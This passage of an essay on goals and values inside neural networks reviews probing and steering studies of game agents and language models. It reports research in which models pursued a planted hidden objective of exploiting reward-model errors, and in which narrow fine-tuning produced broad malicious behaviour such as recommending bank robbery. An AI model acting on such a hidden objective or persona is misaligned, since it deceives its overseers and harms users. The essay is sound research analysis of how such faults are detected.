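| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Edits that worked | Best of several alternatives |
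|---|---|---|---|
| direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network represents what it will do with the boxes far more clearly than which target it is working towards, at least in a form that these probes can read. This makes sense because the network extends paths from all the boxes and targets at once, and its choice of target depends on which paths connect, so it doesn't have to choose a target before looking for a route.

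The best candidate for the agent's goal of getting boxes onto targets is the set of weights that start paths at boxes and targets and join them up. The later study found eight channels that mostly mark where the targets are, but representing the targets' locations, like representing the cheese's location, is not the same as having a goal. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations hold the attitudes that are active at a given moment, while its weights hold lasting ones. On that view, the agent's plan is a temporary intention, and its goal is a lasting disposition to make plans of that kind.

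Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a network that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, since the network uses these activations to choose between paths. The comparison is only approximate. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move in training, so a proper estimate of value would be lower for longer paths, but the activations don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because it finishes building that path first.

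They demonstrated this with a box that could reach its target by a path of 13 squares or one of 7. When they started the network with both paths already drawn except for the last two squares of each, it chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Nothing in the network represents a preference for short routes, although an auditor who saw only the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels would probably attribute that preference to it, and would predict its behaviour well by doing so.

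Both sides of the debate about goal realism can cite the Sokoban network as evidence. Realists can point to internal states that come before the agent's moves and explain them. Reductionists can reply that what we call the goal is spread over the weights that start, extend and choose paths, and that part of it is only a side effect of how fast paths grow.

Retargeting would help to settle the matter. Researchers can change the agent's moves by editing the path channels, but this doesn't show that they can give it a new goal. A better experiment would be to write a false target into the channels that mark targets and see whether the network builds a complete plan to push a box there, including any detours. Even that would only move the target, as in the maze. Changing the goal itself would require editing the weights so that, for example, the same planning machinery kept boxes away from targets.

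### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues told a much larger and more general model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a target square on a grid. It read each grid as text, wrote out its reasoning, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the target, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as going right.

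To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to identify what was in each square. The best probe was right about 75% of the time before the model wrote its reasoning and 60% afterwards. It usually placed the target and the agent within two squares of their actual positions but was much less reliable about walls.

Another probe predicted the model's coming moves. The probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted a complete sequence of five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore held some information about a plan, but nothing as detailed as the 50-move plans in Sokoban.

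The researchers then asked whether the model's moves made sense given the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of moves were the best possible on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They interpret this as evidence that many of the model's mistakes came from an imprecise map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. About 87% of moves were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map predicted behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the target, so if the decoded target is a square or two out of place, some mistakes will look correct by chance. Comparing the moves with maps deliberately shifted by a similar distance would show how much of the 57.9% reflects what the model represented.

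The causal evidence was mostly negative. The researchers took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but this shows very little, because replacing all the activations at the words that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, and replacing all of them just before the answer is almost the same as giving it a different answer. Probes can read the target's location from the activations, but nobody has shown that the model uses the information in those activations to choose its move.

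Perhaps the most revealing result came from a test with two equally short routes to the target, one of which had a key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time, although the key was useless. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

Nothing the researchers decoded would have revealed this. Their map probe could label a square only as the agent, the target, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid, so it could not identify a key. A probe can only find goals that somebody has already thought of. The researchers discovered this extra influence on the model's behaviour by putting an object in its path.

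### Progress instead of a destination

All of these searches assume that an agent with a goal will represent the place it is trying to reach, but research on mice suggests another possibility. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024), El-Gaby and colleagues trained mice to visit four reward locations in a repeating order. The locations changed from task to task, but the structure stayed the same. Experienced mice could use that structure to choose correctly on the first trial of a new task.

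The researchers recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex. Most responded to the mouse's progress towards its next reward, wherever that reward was. One neuron might be most active at the beginning of each trip and another halfway through. The halfway neuron is active around step 2 of a 4-step trip and step 6 of a 12-step trip, so it doesn't represent a place, a distance or a number of steps.

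If a network worked like this, a researcher who looked for the target's location in the progress neurons would find little, even though the mouse was obviously pursuing something. Copying these neurons' activity from one trip to another wouldn't send the mouse to a different place, but might make it behave as if it had nearly arrived. So if editing one structure failed to retarget an agent, that would show that the structure wasn't a stored destination, but not that the agent had no goal.

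Knowing that it is halfway to a goal doesn't tell a mouse which way to go. El-Gaby and colleagues found that some of the progress neurons were also tied to particular earlier steps. For instance, a neuron might respond a fixed number of stages after the mouse had visited a certain place. Together, these neurons tracked the whole sequence of upcoming steps. Among the artificial agents, the closest comparison is therefore the Sokoban network's plan, not the cheese channels.

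Researchers could also look for progress signals in artificial agents. The CoinRun critic's estimate may be a simple one, since it rose towards the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. Arghal and colleagues decoded the distance to the target with an average error of about three steps, but distance and progress are different quantities. Researchers could separate them by comparing short and long journeys at points where the agent has completed the same fraction of each.

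### How the cases score

The three tests for natural kinds give quite different results for these cases. The Sokoban agent appears twice because its plan does better than its goal:

| Candidate | Projection | Common cause | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese channels in the maze agent | Partial: edits work across the maze, but the corner also attracts the agent | Partial: moving the cheese works better than editing all 11 channels | Mostly passes: observation and editing identify the same channels |
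| Plan in the Sokoban agent | Passes: predicts pushes about 50 moves ahead | Passes: editing or erasing the path channels changes behaviour as expected | Passes: probes, channels and weights agree |
| Goal of the Sokoban agent | Passes for new levels of the same game | Open: edits have changed moves, not the end | Partial: behaviour and weights agree, but the next-target probe did badly |
| Target location in GPT-OSS-20B | Partial: predicts most moves, but no better than the real grid does | Fails so far: single-layer edits had no effect | Fails so far: probes and edits disagree |
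| Progress neurons in mice | Passes: the same coding appears with new locations and distances | Open: recording neurons doesn't show what they cause | Open |

The plan in the Sokoban network is the only candidate that passes all three tests, and it is a good example of a natural kind inside a network. It also passes across networks, but only among those with the same design and task. Kim's argument about pain would lead us to expect this sort of local kind.

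The plan also remains useful outside the training conditions. The network learned on boards 10 squares wide, including the edge walls. It failed on some much larger boards because its paths faded before they connected. The researchers diagnosed this using their account of the mechanism. After they strengthened the weights that maintain and extend paths, the network solved a level 40 squares wide. They could not have worked out this repair from knowing only that the agent's goal was to put boxes on targets.

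### From one task to many

The Sokoban and maze networks are unusually easy to study because they are small and their channels have the same layout as the board. A plan or a piece of cheese therefore shows up at the matching position in a channel. A language model has no such layout, and the probe that worked on GPT-OSS-20B had to be non-linear. It identified 75.7% of squares on grids where a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The Sokoban network is more than 10,000 times smaller than GPT-OSS-20B. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other types of network might learn a different algorithm, even for the same game.

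The other feature is that each agent had only one task. If Millidge's argument is right, training puts little pressure on such a network to keep its goal separate from the computations used to pursue it. A separate goal may therefore be easier to find in a more general system than it was in these experiments. The weak results from GPT-OSS-20B don't yet support that possibility, although better editing methods might produce stronger ones.

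Developers also want to find tendencies that persist whatever the instructions are, such as the tendency to seek the key. Researchers can look for these in a language model by changing the task thousands of times and seeing what stays the same. They can't separate such a tendency from the task in an agent that has only one task, because the two always occur together.

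## Searches for values and character inside language models

Researchers now measure what language models prefer roughly by offering a model thousands of pairs of options and checking whether a single ranking explains its choices. If it does, they can look for that ranking in the model's activations and test whether it still predicts the model's choices when the questions change.

### One ranking for thousands of choices

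Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which each model would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which gives each outcome $i$ an average utility $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. It predicts that a language model will choose outcome 1 over outcome 2 with probability

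$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time and the first over the third 98% of the time. With 500 outcomes, 1,000 fitted numbers must account for 124,750 possible pairs, so a good fit isn't automatic.

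The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed an intransitive cycle. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Linear probes predicted the utilities from activations, and in larger models these predictions were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The team concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

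In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) used the same method on GPT-5.1 with 144 classroom scenarios and found that 99.78% of the sampled triples were free of cycles. But a model that only sorted good teaching from bad would avoid most cycles, because each teaching principle had one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that broke it.

The probes raise a similar worry, because models tend to prefer pleasant outcomes and a probe might detect pleasantness without detecting a preference. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to its choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the measured utilities, and at 0.83 when the tasks were on topics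 left out of its training. A probe on a separate model that only encodes the content of text did worse.

The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe, which had rated harmful tasks well below harmless ones, now rated them slightly above. The content-only probe still rated them below. The researchers also steered Gemma's choices by adding the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other, which could move the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

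This is good evidence that Gemma represents how favourable an option is, not just what it involves. But the same kind of steering had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe predicted choices even better. Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that tracked Gemma's preferences, so they claim only that such a representation exists, not that theirs is the only one.

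### Ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about a recession would run from the deepest recession to the mildest. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, and counted how often the models chose the ladder's version. A coherent model should choose a higher version at least as often as a lower one when each is compared with the same statement.

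An average of only 59.5% of these sequences passed across 16 model configurations, and the best configuration reached 80.1%. The models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder about 97% of the time, so they weren't confused about the ladders themselves.

Coherence also did not rise steadily with capability. With reasoning turned off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. It also slightly raised the scores of two other models, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

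Both sets of results can be right, because the ladder test is much less forgiving. A sequence of seven win rates has six steps, and one drop anywhere fails it. If each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, the whole sequence would pass only

$$0.92^6 \approx 61\%$$

of the time. A utility model could fit such choices very well. In fact, the position on the ladder helped to predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders, so the models were responding to the improvements, just not reliably enough to keep every step in order. The two teams also asked for different kinds of prediction. Mazeika and colleagues predicted new pairings of outcomes they had already measured, whereas Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes.

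The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence, though. A model whose win rate never changes also passes, because the rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average win rates were notably flat. The smallest GPT-5.4 model without reasoning had nearly the lowest score but one of the highest rates of statistically detectable upward trends. Some models may therefore score higher partly because they are indifferent to the ladder. The comparison between models also doesn't rule out the rise with scale in the earlier study, since most of the models tested were already capable and developers may have trained the smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge.

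The ladders undermine the idea that a model uses a precise utility function whenever it chooses. They are still compatible with a rough ordering, which may be all that many human preferences amount to.

### Preferences in a different setting

Models' rough preference orderings survive some changes of setting. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, reworded them and placed them after long software logs, and the utilities hardly changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across five models, the broad order of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same, but rankings within a category changed, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47.

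Exchange rates are what made the original findings so troubling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by assuming that the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$ is

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. A rate of ten to one means a gap of $2.3a$ between the two constants. Reducing the gap to $1.4a$ would lower the rate to about four to one without changing which country ranked first. A ranking can therefore easily be projectible when the exchange rate is not. Anyone who reports that a model values one life ten times as much as another should also report what the model was writing at the time.

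Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect how well a model works. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the fits predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. Work for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

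The measured preferences may still be real. A conscientious translator may care which charity a client supports and translate equally well for all of them. But if a preference predicts a model's choices and not its effort, "the model values saving these lives" supports predictions about only one of two kinds of behaviour that people normally expect to go together, and the cluster of properties is smaller than the word "value" suggests.

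### A narrow fault that spreads

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

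This is a test of projection like the one in CoinRun. The descriptions "gives bad advice about cars" and "behaves like a villain" both fit the training examples. Most people would have projected the first, but the model's answers to new questions fitted the second much better. If misconduct in code, medicine and finance had nothing in common inside the model, it would be hard to explain why training on one brought out the others.

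Wang and colleagues looked for what the misaligned models had in common by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most, and steered the model with each. They focused on ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

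When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent's activity rose substantially, although the model still scored zero on the test for misalignment. Models trained on more bad examples of the same type did become misaligned. The latent therefore predicted something the behavioural test couldn't yet detect, as one would hope of a real internal kind.

However, the "toxic persona" latent is only part of the mechanism. Obviously wrong advice also activated latents for sarcasm, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and insecure code had the most unusual pattern. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors. A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other latents become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them makes the models behave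 well again. Many of these caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. So there are at least two kinds of change to explain, increases in some latents and decreases in others, and no single latent is equally effective at causing and reversing misalignment.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to four models with publicly available weights. Steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The team searched a million web pages from a training collection for those most closely connected with these latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the faults spread together because characters who give poisonous advice in stories are often also greedy, cruel and fond of power, so a model that learns to predict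 such stories can learn the traits as a group.

### Whether a direction carries over

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its bad answers and subtracted the average over its good ones to get a direction for misalignment. The directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing a direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in others. The researchers described the models as converging on the same representation of misalignment.

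Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, showed that the agreement depends on the training data. They compared fine-tuned versions of two models, Olmo and Qwen:

| Training sets compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| bad medical advice, bad financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| bad medical advice, insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | Qwen | 0.80 |
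| bad medical advice, the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |

In the last row, rewriting the same advice as code almost halved the similarity, so the direction evidently depends on the form of the training examples as well as on how harmful they are. In one experiment, removing the medical model's direction from that model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the same direction from the insecure-code model raised that model's rate to 15.3%.

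Misconduct also spreads unevenly. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the examples drew worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That correlation is inflated because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at whichever layer gave the best result, but the pattern held for all 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that they could use activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), changing the task, such as from tutoring to critique, reduces the spread more than changing the subject does.

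Li and colleagues use this gradient to argue against the idea that the model has acquired an evil persona. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged close to zero, but it was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo fine-tuned on insecure code had almost the same correlation as Olmo told to be evil. The evidence counts against a persona that takes over completely, but it is compatible with one that is more likely to appear when a question resembles the training examples.

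Similar directions could still come from different mechanisms. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir therefore looked at attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy they ranked 368 heads by how far each pushed the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance.

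The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those heads' outputs in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Moving the shared heads' outputs from one copy to another restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect those heads normally had on the copy's preference for bad answers over good ones.

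This is direct evidence of a common cause, but only a local one, because the final experiments used nine questions and the three copies all came from one small model and were trained on advice. The medical copy still gave misaligned answers to nearly a quarter of the questions after the replacement, so other parts of the network must contribute. The results fit the kind of local reduction that Kim recommended for pain.

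### Directions for traits of character

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for character more directly, using persona vectors. To get the vector for evil, they ran a model first with instructions to be evil and then with instructions to be kind, and took the difference between its average activations. They did the same for other traits, including sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. They used the vectors to predict and steer behaviour, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' activations along them.

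A vector made this way might represent only an instruction to play an evil character. The fine-tuning result makes that less likely, because nobody instructed those models to be evil. This is a modest example of Khalidi's independent handle, since one method found the direction using instructions and another moved the model along it without them. But that movement doesn't show that the direction caused the models' behavior. Li and colleagues also found that misalignment directions vary with the form of the data, so researchers can't assume that one vector for evil will cover every way a model can become evil.

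### Searching for a planted objective

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on documents describing errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had only read about. Its objective was therefore strongly projectible, since the description "does whatever reward models rate highly" predicted behaviour that training had never rewarded.

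Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Interpretability gave investigators useful leads. They found latents connected with reward models and their errors, a subject nobody would otherwise have thought to ask about. But the successful teams could also search the training data, which described those errors openly, so the audit doesn't show that they could have found the objective from the network's internals alone. A latent for reward-model errors might mean only that the model knows about them, just as the earthquake concept in Chalmers's example could belong to a belief or a goal. The teams needed behavioural evidence to show that the model was acting on what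 it knew.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself makes the search easier. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents among the 100 latents whose activity rose most on the fine-tuning data, without using the questions that had revealed the misalignment. They still needed those questions to establish which latents caused the misalignment. They warn that their case was easy because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misconduct was obvious. If a value developed gradually over the whole of training, there would be no obvious earlier version to compare against.

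### How far good training carries

Jon Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that good conduct sometimes spreads as readily as bad conduct did in these experiments. After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

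In the same study, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Those training cases fit both behaving well in general and behaving well only in dilemmas of that sort, and the models seem to have learned something closer to the second. Advice to other people looks much less like the test, so an improvement from training on it is harder to explain as a response to familiar wording. Perhaps advice contains the reasons for good conduct, which apply in more situations than any list of good actions does.

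Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, is less encouraging, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which concerned particular kinds of training and tests. But it suggests that the success with ethical advice depended on the right data, and that developers can't expect the same whenever they train a model to behave well.

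The quick cures for emergent misalignment may not be evidence against this, because they may restore an existing disposition instead of creating one. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had behaved well until it was trained on insecure code. Brief training on correct health advice then reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%. Although the broad misalignment had almost gone, the model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than a model cured with secure code. This is what one would expect if the misalignment and the insecure coding were separate dispositions that the original fine-tuning had produced together.

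### Whose values they are

"The model is evil" could mean any of three things, each of which supports different predictions: the trained network has evil values, a character it plays has them, or the model is behaving badly in one conversation.

If a value belongs to the network itself, it should show up whatever the network is doing. A few broad preferences seem to meet this standard, since Trhlik and colleagues found much the same order of preference across all their writing tasks, but finer preferences don't. Even asking a question directly, with no writing task attached, did not give a neutral measure of the models' underlying preferences. On subjective questions about countries, all five models leaned further towards richer countries than their average when asked directly, and further towards poorer ones when writing video scripts. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference shared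 by every character, as one might expect if a single agent were behind them all, and found no clear sign of one.

They did find machinery shared between characters. The evil character's preferences were slightly opposed to those of the default assistant, with a correlation of −0.15. Yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of +0.24, using the activations produced while Gemma played that part. Steering along the probe's direction controlled the choices of every character they tried. The network seems to represent "preferred" in a common way across characters, while the character determines what is preferred. That shared representation could be a natural kind within the network even if no particular set of preferences were permanent.

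Characters are better candidates for having values. A villain's traits occur together in a model, plausibly because they occur together in stories on the web, and steering with one latent can bring out several of them. This resembles Boyd's account of natural kinds, in which a mechanism holds a cluster of properties together. If values belong to characters, one network can contain several sets of values, each of which can be used to predict the network's behavior while its character is active.

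The difficulty is to know which character is active and how often. *Persona corruption and role miscasting*, a forum post on emergent misalignment, distinguishes two ways that fine-tuning could cause it. In outline, the chance of a bad answer to a prompt is a sum over the roles $r$ that a model might play:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{bad} \mid r, \text{prompt})$$

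Corruption changes the second factor by making every role behave worse, while miscasting changes the first by making a bad role appear in more situations. Suppose a model plays a helpful assistant 98% of the time and a villain 2% of the time. If the assistant gives bad answers 1% of the time and the villain 90%, about 3% of all answers are bad. Fine-tuning could raise this to 30% through corruption, by making the assistant give bad answers 29% of the time, or through miscasting, by making the villain appear 33% of the time.

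Counting bad answers alone can't show whether the assistant has been corrupted or the model has been miscast. Reminding the model that it is a helpful assistant should do little good if the assistant has been corrupted, but might solve most of the problem if the model has been miscast. Some evidence points to miscasting. After Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character unlike ChatGPT. Miscasting could also explain why models misbehave less in situations that are less like the training examples. Neither finding rules out some corruption as well.

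Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that each conversation might have its own values. If so, a finding about one conversation would be weak evidence about the next unless something made them alike. Conversations with the same model often are alike, because they start from the same weights and many have similar instructions. "Conversations in which this model writes a video script" could be a useful category, and even a natural kind, if the same mechanism produced the same leanings each time. An auditor would then have to sample the kinds of conversation a model will have after release, because finding no problem in one kind would offer limited assurance about the others.

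Present evidence best supports claims about the values of a character within a particular model that also give some indication of when the character appears. Even such claims may not carry over from a character created by instructions to one created by training. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, the probes for the sadist and the default assistant each predicted almost nothing about the other character's preferences.
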